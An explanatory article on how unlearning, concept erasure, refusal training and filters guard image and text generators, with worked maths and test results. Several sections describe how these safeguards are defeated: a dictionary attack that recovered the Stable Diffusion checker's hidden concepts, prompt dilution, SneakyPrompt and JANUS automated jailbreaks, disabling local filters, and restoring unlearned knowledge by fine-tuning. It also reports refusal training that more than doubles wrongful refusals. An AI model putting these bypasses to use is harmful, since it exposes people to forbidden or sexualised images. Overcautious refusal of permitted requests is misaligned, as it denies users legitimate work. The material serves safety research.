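# Machine unlearning, refusal training and filters as safeguards for generative AI models

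## Where unlearning, refusal training and filters act

Generative AI models produce text, pictures and other media in response to a prompt, usually a typed request. They learn from very large collections of existing material, some of which developers would rather not pass on, such as weapons instructions or pornography. Developers have three common ways to keep such content from users. Unlearning changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the content. Researchers call this concept erasure when the target is something an image model can draw, like nudity or a painter's style. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Filters are separate checks on the prompt or the output that leave the model unchanged.

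### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to make a toxic gas at home. A prompt filter may check the request before it reaches the main model. The filter can be a list of banned words or a second model that classifies requests as acceptable or unacceptable. If it flags the request, the system sends a stock reply without running the main model.

If the request passes the input filter, it reaches the model, where both refusal training and unlearning act. Refusal training makes the model likely to refuse a request like this one, though all the chemistry knowledge may still be in the model. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge. When it has worked, the model may still answer, but the answer is useless. An output filter then checks the model's response and can withhold it.

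The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Filters are part of the system. Refusal training and unlearning change the model itself, so a copy of the model file includes their effects but not necessarily the filters.

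OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a working arrangement for pictures. A language model checks each request against policy before the image model receives it. A separate safety model then examines the prompt and any uploaded picture, and afterwards the finished image, before the user sees anything. OpenAI's name for the earliest check is "upstream refusals", but it works as a filter, since it leaves the image model's weights alone. (A model that can only draw has no way to decline in words. Something in front of it has to do the refusing.)

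OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and the safeguards around it on prompts that OpenAI staff had designed to produce forbidden images. Of these prompts, 77.0 percent led to a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent led to a forbidden image being shown. For sexual content, 10.4 percent led to a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 89.1 percent, and 0.52 percent led to a forbidden image being shown. The set of prompts was fixed, so the figures do not cover an attacker who rewrites the prompt after every block.

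### Weights, tokens and noise

Language models and image models are both neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights, which are adjusted during training. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights to reduce errors in its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or with rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Refusal training is a type of fine-tuning, and many unlearning methods work the same way mechanically.

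A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token xₜ given the tokens before it is written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where θ stands for the model's weights. The system samples a token from these probabilities or takes the most likely one, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

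Refusal training uses the same process to raise the probability of an opening like "I can't help with that" after a harmful request. Gradient ascent, an early unlearning method, is in effect pretraining in reverse. It changes θ to lower the log-probability of every sentence in the forget set, the examples whose influence developers want to remove. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, credit the method's use on language models to Jang and colleagues in 2023. Gradient ascent becomes unstable in large models, so developers often train at the same time on a retain set, examples on which the model must keep performing as before.

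Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion make pictures by removing noise. Developers add a known amount of random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of the estimate, and repeats, typically for tens of steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed representation, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

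The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns words into lists of numbers. The denoising network takes in these numbers at every step. Most systems then strengthen their effect by computing two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerating the difference:

guided estimate = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the network's noise estimate and s is the guidance scale, usually well above 1. A larger s makes the picture match the prompt more closely. Concept erasure can change the denoising network so that the word "nude" no longer leads it to produce nudity, or change the text encoder so that it no longer gives the network a usable representation of the word. Other wording may still have the same effect. Feng and colleagues raise this objection to early definitions of concept erasure, which required only that the concept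 be absent when the prompt named it.

### From deletion requests to dangerous knowledge

The idea of unlearning is older than its present use. In 2001, Cauwenberghs and Poggio worked out how to remove a training example from a support vector machine, a comparatively simple classifier. Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, for systems that could forget data and everything derived from it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gave the subject its early purpose. Its Article 17 lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Many researchers took this right to cover models trained on the data as well, though lawyers still dispute that reading. Deleting a whole model because one person objected seems excessive, so the technical problem became how to remove that person's contribution.

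Generative models widened the aims of unlearning. The position paper *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) counted 810 preprints on unlearning up to early December 2024, more than half of them (428) from that year. Of the 790 posted since 2016, only 106 mentioned the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. Copyright and safety had also become motives by then. An interim scientific report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul suggested that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making explosives, bioweapons and chemical weapons.

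Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider unlearning best suited to privacy, because a deletion request identifies particular records. A dangerous capability is not confined to particular records, so a model that has lost one synthesis route may reconstruct it from the harmless chemistry it retains. In mid-2026, reliable unlearning of dangerous capabilities was still a research goal, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026).

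### Retraining as the reference standard

Success has a clear meaning, at least for a deletion request. A new model trained from scratch on the training data D without the forget set F is unaffected by F. An unlearning method succeeds to the extent that nobody can tell the model it produces from this retrained one.

Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The comparison is therefore between distributions of models. One common version, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out, borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about any one record. It requires, for every set R of possible models, that

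Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

and that the same hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Small positive values allow approximate unlearning.

A model can meet this standard perfectly and still answer questions about the forget set, because the retrained model might answer them too. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a shape classifier whose forget set contains two circles and a star. After retraining without them, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Retraining therefore fails to meet the goal of someone who wanted the model to lose circles altogether. The researchers propose calling the deletion of particular examples "untraining" and keeping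 "unlearning" for the harder aim of matching a model trained without any example of the concept.

Safety requires the harder aim, but the forget set is then hard to choose, because it is unclear which documents teach a model to make a toxic molecule. Bogen and colleagues point out that one can derive formulas for some toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, which few people would want a model to forget.

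Retraining is also expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers could save up deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining, but Gray and Smith (2025) record doubts about that in *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting of academic experts and data-protection regulators. As a family of models matures, its developer may prefer to keep updating an old base model. Some methods get exact results at lower cost. The best known, SISA, splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion means retraining only the part it affects. The developer has to plan for this before training begins, so SISA can't be used on existing models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also describes the overhead as prohibitive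 for large language models.

Feng and colleagues go further and reject retraining as a gold standard for generative models. They object that it is expensive, that separate runs produce different weights, and that a retrained model still generalises from data similar to what was removed. The objection about separate runs is much weaker when comparing distributions of models rather than individual models. But estimating a distribution requires retraining many models, when retraining even one is already too expensive. Most claims about unlearning in large models therefore rest on weaker evidence, usually a set of test questions.

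### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues divide what is called unlearning into two goals, removal and suppression. Removal takes the influence of particular training data out of the weights, as retraining without that data does. Suppression makes the model less likely to output certain content, though the information may remain in the weights. They find that most unlearning methods for generative models aim at suppression and guarantee nothing about what the weights still contain. Some of these methods train or edit the model further, while others put filters around it, which some researchers also present as unlearning. Bogen and colleagues consider these methods closer to alignment, which means steering a model's behaviour in general, than to unlearning.

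Researchers disagree about what counts as "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term, would reserve it for methods that aim to match a retrained model, and would call the rest suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal. Triantafillou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and would use the term for the removal of whole concepts. Much of the literature applies it to any change meant to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned something, so readers cannot tell from a method's name which goal it reached. The experts whose views Gray and Smith summarise agreed that, as of July 2025, most developers relied on suppression filters and that neither retraining nor weight-editing was routinely used for unlearning.

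Suppressing an output does not guarantee removal, because the model can still hold the information behind it. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten content by brief fine-tuning, by manipulating the model's internal activations, and even by quantization, a routine step that stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The quantization result is the most telling because lower precision adds no knowledge, so the model must already have held whatever was recovered. They also imagine a developer who trained a model on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems and must now unlearn them. If the model only learns to fail on those problems, it will pass an unlearning test made up of them, but may keep the reasoning skill it gained from the data.

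Removal also does not guarantee suppression, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a model retrained without any record of a certain phone number may still produce that number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. An image generator can likewise draw Mickey Mouse without having trained on Disney's own pictures. Bogen and colleagues use the term "latent information" for content that appears in no training example but that a trained model can derive from several. Users can also paste a passage on the removed subject into the prompt, and the model may have enough remaining skill to use the facts in it. Shumailov and colleagues named this "ununlearning" in 2024.

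A wider deletion would help, but to be sure that a model never draws Spiderman, one might have to remove comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. An output filter also has a drawback. It must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole keeps knowledge that the model may have lost.

Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many cases interested parties really want suppression. That seems right for most misuse, since instructions for making a weapon help nobody if the model never outputs them. But whether suppression works depends on who is trying to extract the instructions and with what tools.

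### What the attacker can reach

Tests of these safeguards differ enormously in what they allow the attacker to do. Four levels of access cover most of them.

| Access level | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Asks for the content in plain words | Use of the system |
| Adversarial prompts | Rewords, translates or disguises the request, and learns from the replies | Use of the system, time and some skill |
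| Prompts optimised with the weights | Runs a program that uses the model's internal calculations to search for a prompt that works | The model file, or that of a similar model |
| Editing or fine-tuning the weights | Changes the model itself, or runs it without its filters | The model file |

Ordinary questions and adversarial prompts (often called jailbreaks) need only prompt access, where the attacker sends text and reads the output. Optimised prompts need the model's weights during the search, because the search program uses them to work out which changes to the prompt make the forbidden output more likely. The finished prompt may also work on a hosted service whose weights only the company has. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

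A claim that a safeguard is durable is of little use without the level at which the safeguard was tested. A model that seems to have lost knowledge when asked ordinary questions may still produce it in response to other prompts. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which a paraphrase, a translation or a jailbreak was enough to bring the content back. A safeguard that withstands those prompts can still fail against fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues list half a dozen papers in which fine-tuning on a handful of examples restored knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

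An attacker's level of access can change which of two safeguards is more effective. On a hosted service, the attacker cannot remove the filter and has to find a prompt that gets past it. Once the developer publishes the weights, the attacker can run the model without the filter, and an unlearning method that looked weaker on the hosted service becomes the only obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the safeguards on downloadable models as relatively easy to remove, and names careful curation of the training data as currently the hardest to remove.

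An attacker's persistence matters as well as their access. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, notes that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. That figure is for prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7 percent per attempt would produce that result, and in a test that allowed one attempt per prompt, the same safeguard would appear to stop about 93 percent of attacks.

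## Stable Diffusion's image filter and the prompt filters that followed

In August 2022, Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, twelve days after announcing a controlled release for researchers. The public version included a filter called the safety checker, which examines each finished image and replaces it with a black one if it appears explicit. The developers added the checker three days before the public release and did not document it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how it operates from the source code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

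### How the checker judges a picture

The checker uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned pictures so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. The embedding of the word "nude" should therefore be close to the embeddings of pictures of nude people.

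The checker measures closeness by cosine similarity. For a picture embedding v and a text embedding c, this is

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

where v · c is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖v‖ and ‖c‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Once Stable Diffusion has finished a picture, the checker goes through three steps:

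1. It adjusts the pixel values to resemble CLIP's training data and runs the picture through CLIP's image network, which returns an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. It compares this embedding with three stored embeddings for "special care" concepts, all of them phrases for children. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the checker lowers every threshold in the next step by 0.01.
3. It compares the picture's embedding with 17 stored embeddings for sexual concepts. Each has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If even one similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black picture.

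Here is a smaller checker with three concepts and invented numbers:

| Concept | Threshold | Similarity to a painted nude | Similarity to a swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nude" | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.195 |
| "sexual" | 0.190 | 0.170 | 0.150 |
| "explicit" | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.160 |

The checker blanks the painting because 0.240 is above 0.200, though the other two similarities are below their thresholds. The swimmer's picture passes, but if it matched a special care concept, the threshold for "nude" would drop to 0.190 and the checker would blank it too.

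The filter checks the generated image and ignores the prompt. A user who asks for a landscape will see a black square if the model happens to produce a nude, while a request for a nude isn't blocked if the result is a landscape.

### What the checker covered and missed

The public code contained the checker's concepts only as embeddings, without the corresponding words. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they left out the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content, but this also prevented outsiders from knowing what the checker would block.

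The researchers found the words with a dictionary attack, a standard way to recover weak passwords from their scrambled form. They ran CLIP's text network over lists of common English words, profanities, body parts and large Reddit forums, looking for embeddings that matched the stored ones. Each run took about a minute on a rented graphics card. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. A list that later appeared in an online repository of LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets, confirmed that the attack had worked.

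All 17 concepts were sexual. The checker let through violence and gore, including violence against children, and it placed no limit on realistic pictures of real people. The special care step did not help with violence because it only lowered the thresholds for sexual concepts.

Sexual content could also get through. Rando and colleagues describe "prompt dilution", which adds unrelated detail to a request so that the explicit part takes up less of the picture. An embedding summarises the whole picture, so each added object moves the embedding further from that of a single word like "nude". One diluted prompt got past the checker about half the time. The researchers suggest cutting a picture into parts and checking each separately, or further training CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

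The figure of one half applies to a single prompt, and they did not try to measure how often the checker fails overall. Their finding about coverage is much better supported because it comes directly from the list of concepts.

### Why users can switch it off

The checker is a separate step in public code, so anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can skip it and get the same pictures unscreened. This works because the model keeps everything it learned about nudity and generates the full explicit picture before the checker blanks it. Erased Stable Diffusion is a method for erasing concepts from the same model, so it leaves no separate step to skip.

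A filter that users can switch off is still useful to those who want it on, such as a developer building a drawing app for schools. Rando and colleagues worried mainly about these developers, who could not tell from the undocumented code that they needed another safeguard against violent pictures. They recommend that companies document their filters publicly, including known weaknesses. They also expect careful selection of training pictures to prevent misuse much better than any output filter.

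### Filters on the prompt

A filter can also check the prompt before the model generates an image. A list of banned words takes almost no compute to run, but it misses synonyms, misspellings and other languages, and it can block a question about breast cancer. A text classifier, which scores each prompt, catches many paraphrases that a word list misses, though it is less reliable on wording unlike its training examples.

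Blocking a prompt before generation saves the computation needed to make a picture, but the filter can use only the text of the request. The filter and the image model also process that text separately, usually with different networks, so a prompt that the filter scores as harmless may still produce an explicit image.

*SneakyPrompt* (2023) presented the first automated attack to exploit this gap. Its program starts from a prompt that the filter blocks, replaces the sensitive words with other strings, submits the result and uses the response to choose its next attempt. An attempt succeeds only if the prompt passes the filter and the picture still shows the forbidden content. Earlier attacks on text classifiers had ignored the picture, so a prompt could pass the filter without producing that content. *SneakyPrompt* compared several search strategies, from brute force to reinforcement learning,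 in which the program learns from rewards which replacements tend to succeed.

The attack needs only prompt access. It produced forbidden images from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's hosted image generator at the time, although the researchers could not inspect its filter. They discuss training the filter on such prompts and filtering out unusual tokens as possible defences.

Newer image models are still vulnerable. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, *JANUS* (2026), an attack that adjusts a distribution of prompts instead of a single prompt, succeeded 43.15 percent of the time, compared with 25.30 percent for earlier methods.

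Automated searches have a weakness against a hosted service because they learn from failed attempts, which the company can record. It can't record attempts on a copy of the model that someone runs at home. OpenAI, for example, reviews conversations for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts that show a repeated pattern.

### Layers in hosted image generators

A company that hosts its own generator can combine several safeguards and expect them all to stay in place. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the combination OpenAI used for the image generation it added to ChatGPT in March 2025.

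The chat model's refusal training can lead it to decline a request before calling the image generator. If it does call the generator, filters screen the request and then the finished picture, much as in ChatGPT Images 2.5. These filters include classifiers for child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI tested the stack with and without the chat model's refusals. This is one of the few published measurements of what refusal training adds to filters. The company hired outside testers to attack the system, then reran the safeguards on thousands of their conversations as an automated test. It also used synthetic conversations and a set of prompts meant to resemble real use. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted into failure rates, so lower is better.

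| Test set | Forbidden output, filters only | Forbidden output, filters and refusals | Wrongful refusals, filters only | Wrongful refusals, filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the outside testers' conversations, adding refusals to the filters cut forbidden output by about a third but more than doubled wrongful refusals. The effect was largest for violent, abusive or hateful pictures, where forbidden output fell from 8.6 to 4.8 percent and wrongful refusals rose from 8.3 to 20.5 percent. For erotic content, forbidden output was 2.9 percent with the filters alone, and refusals lowered it only to 2.1 percent.

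The difference probably has to do with the policies. OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction and art but tries to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence in some contexts. This line is harder to draw than one around erotic pictures, and a cautious chat model will refuse many legitimate requests.

These results don't show whether filters or refusals are stronger, because OpenAI did not test refusals alone. The conversations were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more often than the table shows.

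The same document gives an example of suppression. The model can imitate some artists when a prompt names them. OpenAI left that ability in place and added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist.

### How much the layers overlap

A second filter helps only if it catches what the first one misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives enough detail to check this. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to produce forbidden ones. An automated grader, which judged each picture ten times, found that 685 of them (22.0 percent) broke the rules. OpenAI then measured how many of the 685 each filter would have caught:

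| Outcome | Pictures | Share of the 685 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the image filter | 598 | 87.3% |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 | 77.2% |
| Caught by the prompt filter alone | 60 | 8.8% |
| Caught by at least one filter | 658 | 96.1% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 3.9% |

Adding the prompt filter to the image filter cut the number of missed pictures from 87 to 27. If the two filters made their mistakes independently, both would have missed about 20 of the pictures (0.127 × 0.228 × 685), so their mistakes are only slightly correlated.

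OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before drawing. It is trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones in this mode, and only 6.7 percent of the resulting pictures broke the rules. The filters caught a smaller share of those, 87.5 percent, but about 0.8 percent of all pictures were forbidden and undetected, close to the 0.9 percent in the ordinary mode. Perhaps the model had already handled the blatant requests and left the filters with the difficult ones. A filter's catch rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how safe the whole system is.

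Failure rates from different tests are also hard to compare. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 in September 2026, it retested Images 2.0 as a baseline. Images 2.0 showed a forbidden picture for 1.64 percent of prompts, nearly twice the April figure for the ordinary mode. Both versions of Images 2.5 did slightly better in the September test, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

The share of prompts that the filters block depends heavily on the subject. For prompts about violence and gore, the stronger version of Images 2.5 produced a harmless picture 83.1 percent of the time, and the filters blocked 16.3 percent. For sexual prompts, the proportions were roughly reversed. Without its filters, the system would probably produce harmful images much more often for sexual prompts than for violent ones, though the sexual prompts may have been more direct.

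### Grok's image editing in January 2026

A company that hosts its own model controls the safeguards, but it still has to choose them well. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into the social network X. Users could reply to someone's post, tag Grok and ask it to alter a photograph in it. The Washington Times (2026) reported an international backlash over complaints that people were using Grok to sexualise or undress real people in photographs, including children.

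On January 14, X announced that it had blocked all users from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. As DW reported, the company also began to block the generation of pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures are illegal. It limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool.

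Only some of these rules filter by content. The subscription rule instead reduces the number of people who can use the tool and makes them easier to identify, and the geographical rule depends on the user's location.

The Washington Times cited multiple reports that the editing block was not yet working, and TechSpot mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. X later gave users a setting to stop Grok from editing photographs they upload. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* noted that the setting only prevents edits requested by tagging Grok in a reply, which leaves many workarounds. The article judged the January limits a partial success at best. These reports show that people got around the block, but none gives a failure rate.

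This kind of abuse is hard to filter because a picture of an adult in a bikini is usually unobjectionable. The harm comes from the lack of consent, which no image classifier can detect. X's rule therefore covers revealing pictures of real people in general, which also stops people from editing their own holiday photographs.

### Pictures blocked by mistake

Every filter with a threshold lets through some content it should block and blocks some it should allow. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, its checker blanked 8 of 15 attempts, none of them explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blanked none. CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for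 work). The checker also flagged some abstract images.

Companies sometimes accept such errors on purpose. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it did not let users edit uploaded photographs of children, and it built a classifier to recognise them, tuned to label doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier correctly identified 97 percent of the photorealistic children, but one in five of the images it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else. Some young-looking adults will therefore be unable to edit their own photographs. That seems a reasonable trade-off for protecting children, but the same tuning would be much harder to defend in a filter for, say, political satire.

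Small error rates also add up. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its users make 4 billion images a week. If its filters wrongly blocked one request in a thousand, they would wrongly block roughly 4 million requests a week. OpenAI reported wrongful refusals for GPT-4o in 2025, but its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no such figure, even though a generator that refused every request would produce no forbidden pictures in either test.

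## Erased Stable Diffusion: removing a concept from an image model

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is a short round of extra training that makes Stable Diffusion stop drawing one named concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method. It changes the model's weights, so users can't switch it off as they can the safety checker.

Retraining the model without explicit images would also change the weights. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained this way, which took 150,000 GPU-hours according to Gandikota and colleagues. On 4,703 test prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, about half of the 796 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced. ESD takes 1,000 small training steps and needs only the name of the concept.

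### Training a model to steer away from a word

ESD reverses the guidance that normally pulls a picture towards the prompt, and trains the result into the weights:

ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) ← ε_θ*(xₜ, t) − η × [ε_θ*(xₜ, c, t) − ε_θ*(xₜ, t)]

The symbols mean the following:

- θ* is the set of weights of the original model, which stay frozen, and θ is the set of weights of the copy that ESD edits.
- xₜ is a partly denoised picture, and t is the step it has reached.
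- c is the text that names the concept, such as "nudity".
- ε_θ*(xₜ, c, t) is the frozen model's noise prediction when it receives c, and ε_θ*(xₜ, t) is its prediction without a prompt.
- η is the strength of the erasure.
- The arrow means that training moves the edited model's prediction, on the left, towards the target on the right.

A noise prediction consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose that for one of them the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the word "nudity", so the word adds 0.3. At strength 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and at strength 3 it is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. A target of 0.2 would teach the model to ignore the word. ESD's targets are lower than that, so the word now pushes the picture away from nudity. Guidance then enlarges the push. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. For a model edited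 at strength 1, it is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, if the edit has left the prediction without a prompt at 0.2.

The formula comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want the edited model to produce a picture x with probability

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η

so that a picture becomes rarer the more strongly the original model associates it with c. Bayes' rule replaces P(c | x) with P(x | c) P(c) / P(x). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x leaves a difference between two gradients, one with the concept and one without. A diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of such a gradient, up to a scaling factor, which gives the training target above.

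Each training step runs like this:

1. The edited copy starts from noise and partly draws a picture of the concept.
2. The frozen model predicts the noise in that unfinished picture twice, with the concept's name and without it.
3. The program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. It adjusts the edited copy's weights to bring its own prediction closer to the target.

Ordinary diffusion training needs real pictures because the model learns to predict the noise that developers added to them. Here the frozen model provides the training target and the edited copy generates the partly denoised image, so nobody has to collect pornography to erase it. (A variant for erasing a single artwork does start from the real image.) The method also has no retain set, and nothing in the formula rewards the model for drawing everything else as before. The short training and the choice of which weights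 to change probably protect the other concepts.

### Cross-attention and the other layers

The prompt enters the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. There, each region of the unfinished picture produces a list of numbers called a query, and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys to set how much each token affects each region, then mixes in the tokens' values accordingly. The other layers process the picture itself.

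Gandikota and colleagues show how cross-attention and self-attention differ using two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had "car" in its prompt. Self-attention, which relates regions of the picture to each other, contributed to the car in both pictures, but cross-attention contributed only when the prompt included the word.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits erasing the style tied to an artist's name. ESD-u trains all the other layers and suits erasing a subject that must not appear whatever the prompt. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed some Van Gogh-like features from pictures in other artists' styles. ESD-x mostly confined the change to prompts that named him.

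Erasing nudity calls for ESD-u because Stable Diffusion often generates nudes that users did not request. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (*Safe Latent Diffusion*, 2022) gave the model prompts of the form "Japanese body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35 percent of the images were explicit nudes, and for Japan over 75 percent were.

### Safe Latent Diffusion: steering without changing the weights

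Schramowski and colleagues had already used similar arithmetic for their own safeguard, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which acts while the model is making a picture. At each step the system computes a third noise estimate, for a fixed text that lists unwanted subjects such as violence, nudity and drug use. It then steers towards the prompt and away from this list:

guided estimate = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt) − γ]

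γ = μ × [ε(unwanted) − ε(no prompt)]

As before, s is the guidance scale. μ differs for each number in the estimate. It is zero where the prompt isn't leading towards the unwanted subjects, and can rise to 1 where the prompt is. For example, if one of these numbers is 0.2 without a prompt, 0.4 with the prompt and 0.5 with the unwanted text, and s is 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.7. With μ at 1, SLD gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.55.

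SLD has four strength settings. The weakest removes superficial blood splatters, the medium setting may put a bikini on a nude figure, and the stronger ones produce something more like a dress. All but the strongest start only after several steps, so that the composition can settle first. On the researchers' own test prompts, the strongest setting cut the share of images that two classifiers flagged as inappropriate from 39 to 9 percent. Most of the remaining flags may be false alarms, since the classifiers wrongly flag harmless images at about that rate.

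This puts SLD between unlearning and filtering. It leaves the weights unchanged and runs as a separate step, so someone with the code can turn it off, as with the safety checker. But it alters the picture as it forms, whereas a filter can only pass or block a finished one. SLD also depends on the model having learned the content it steers away from, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data. They acknowledge the risk that someone could reverse the guidance to generate mostly inappropriate images.

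### The nudity and artist-style tests

The 4,703 test prompts, called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), also come from the SLD project. Schramowski and colleagues collected them by searching Lexica, a site that stores Stable Diffusion users' prompts and pictures, for 26 keywords covering seven kinds of inappropriate content. A toxicity classifier flagged only 1.5 percent of the prompts, so a filter on their wording would have caught very few.

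Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD-u at strength 1, generated a picture for each prompt and ran the nudity detector NudeNet on the results. The number of images with exposed body parts fell 83 percent, from 796 to 134. SLD and the retrained Stable Diffusion 2.0 both achieved smaller reductions in the same test.

The size of the effect is less certain than that figure suggests. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from an overlapping team, reports a 64 percent reduction for ESD-u with the same prompts and detector. Different detector settings might explain the gap. The lead over SLD also depends on the measure. When the ESD researchers added a broader classifier alongside NudeNet, the two together flagged 16 percent of the images that ESD-u at strength 1 produced from the sexual prompts, compared with 35 percent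 for the unedited model, 14 percent for medium SLD and 6 percent for the strongest SLD.

Erasing "nudity" had little effect on violence, where the share of flagged images fell only from 43 to 37 percent. When the researchers instead erased SLD's whole list of unwanted subjects, the share fell to 24 percent.

The researchers used human ratings to test how well artists' styles had been erased. They chose four contemporary artists, including Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan, and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen participants gave about 170 answers each. For each answer, they looked at five real works by an artist and another image, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made that image. The researchers compared ESD-x with SLD and with negative prompts, a common technique in which the user names something to avoid.

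| Further image | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation by unedited Stable Diffusion | 3.21 |
| Imitation with the artist suppressed by a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Imitation with the artist suppressed by SLD | 2.00 |
| Imitation after ESD-x erased the artist | 1.12 |
| Imitation after ESD-x erased a different artist | 2.92 |

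Participants were unsure even about genuine works, so small differences near 3 mean little, but the drop to 1.12 is clear. However, the panel had only thirteen people, and every prompt named the artist, which is the case ESD-x is designed for.

### Unified Concept Editing: the new weights in one calculation

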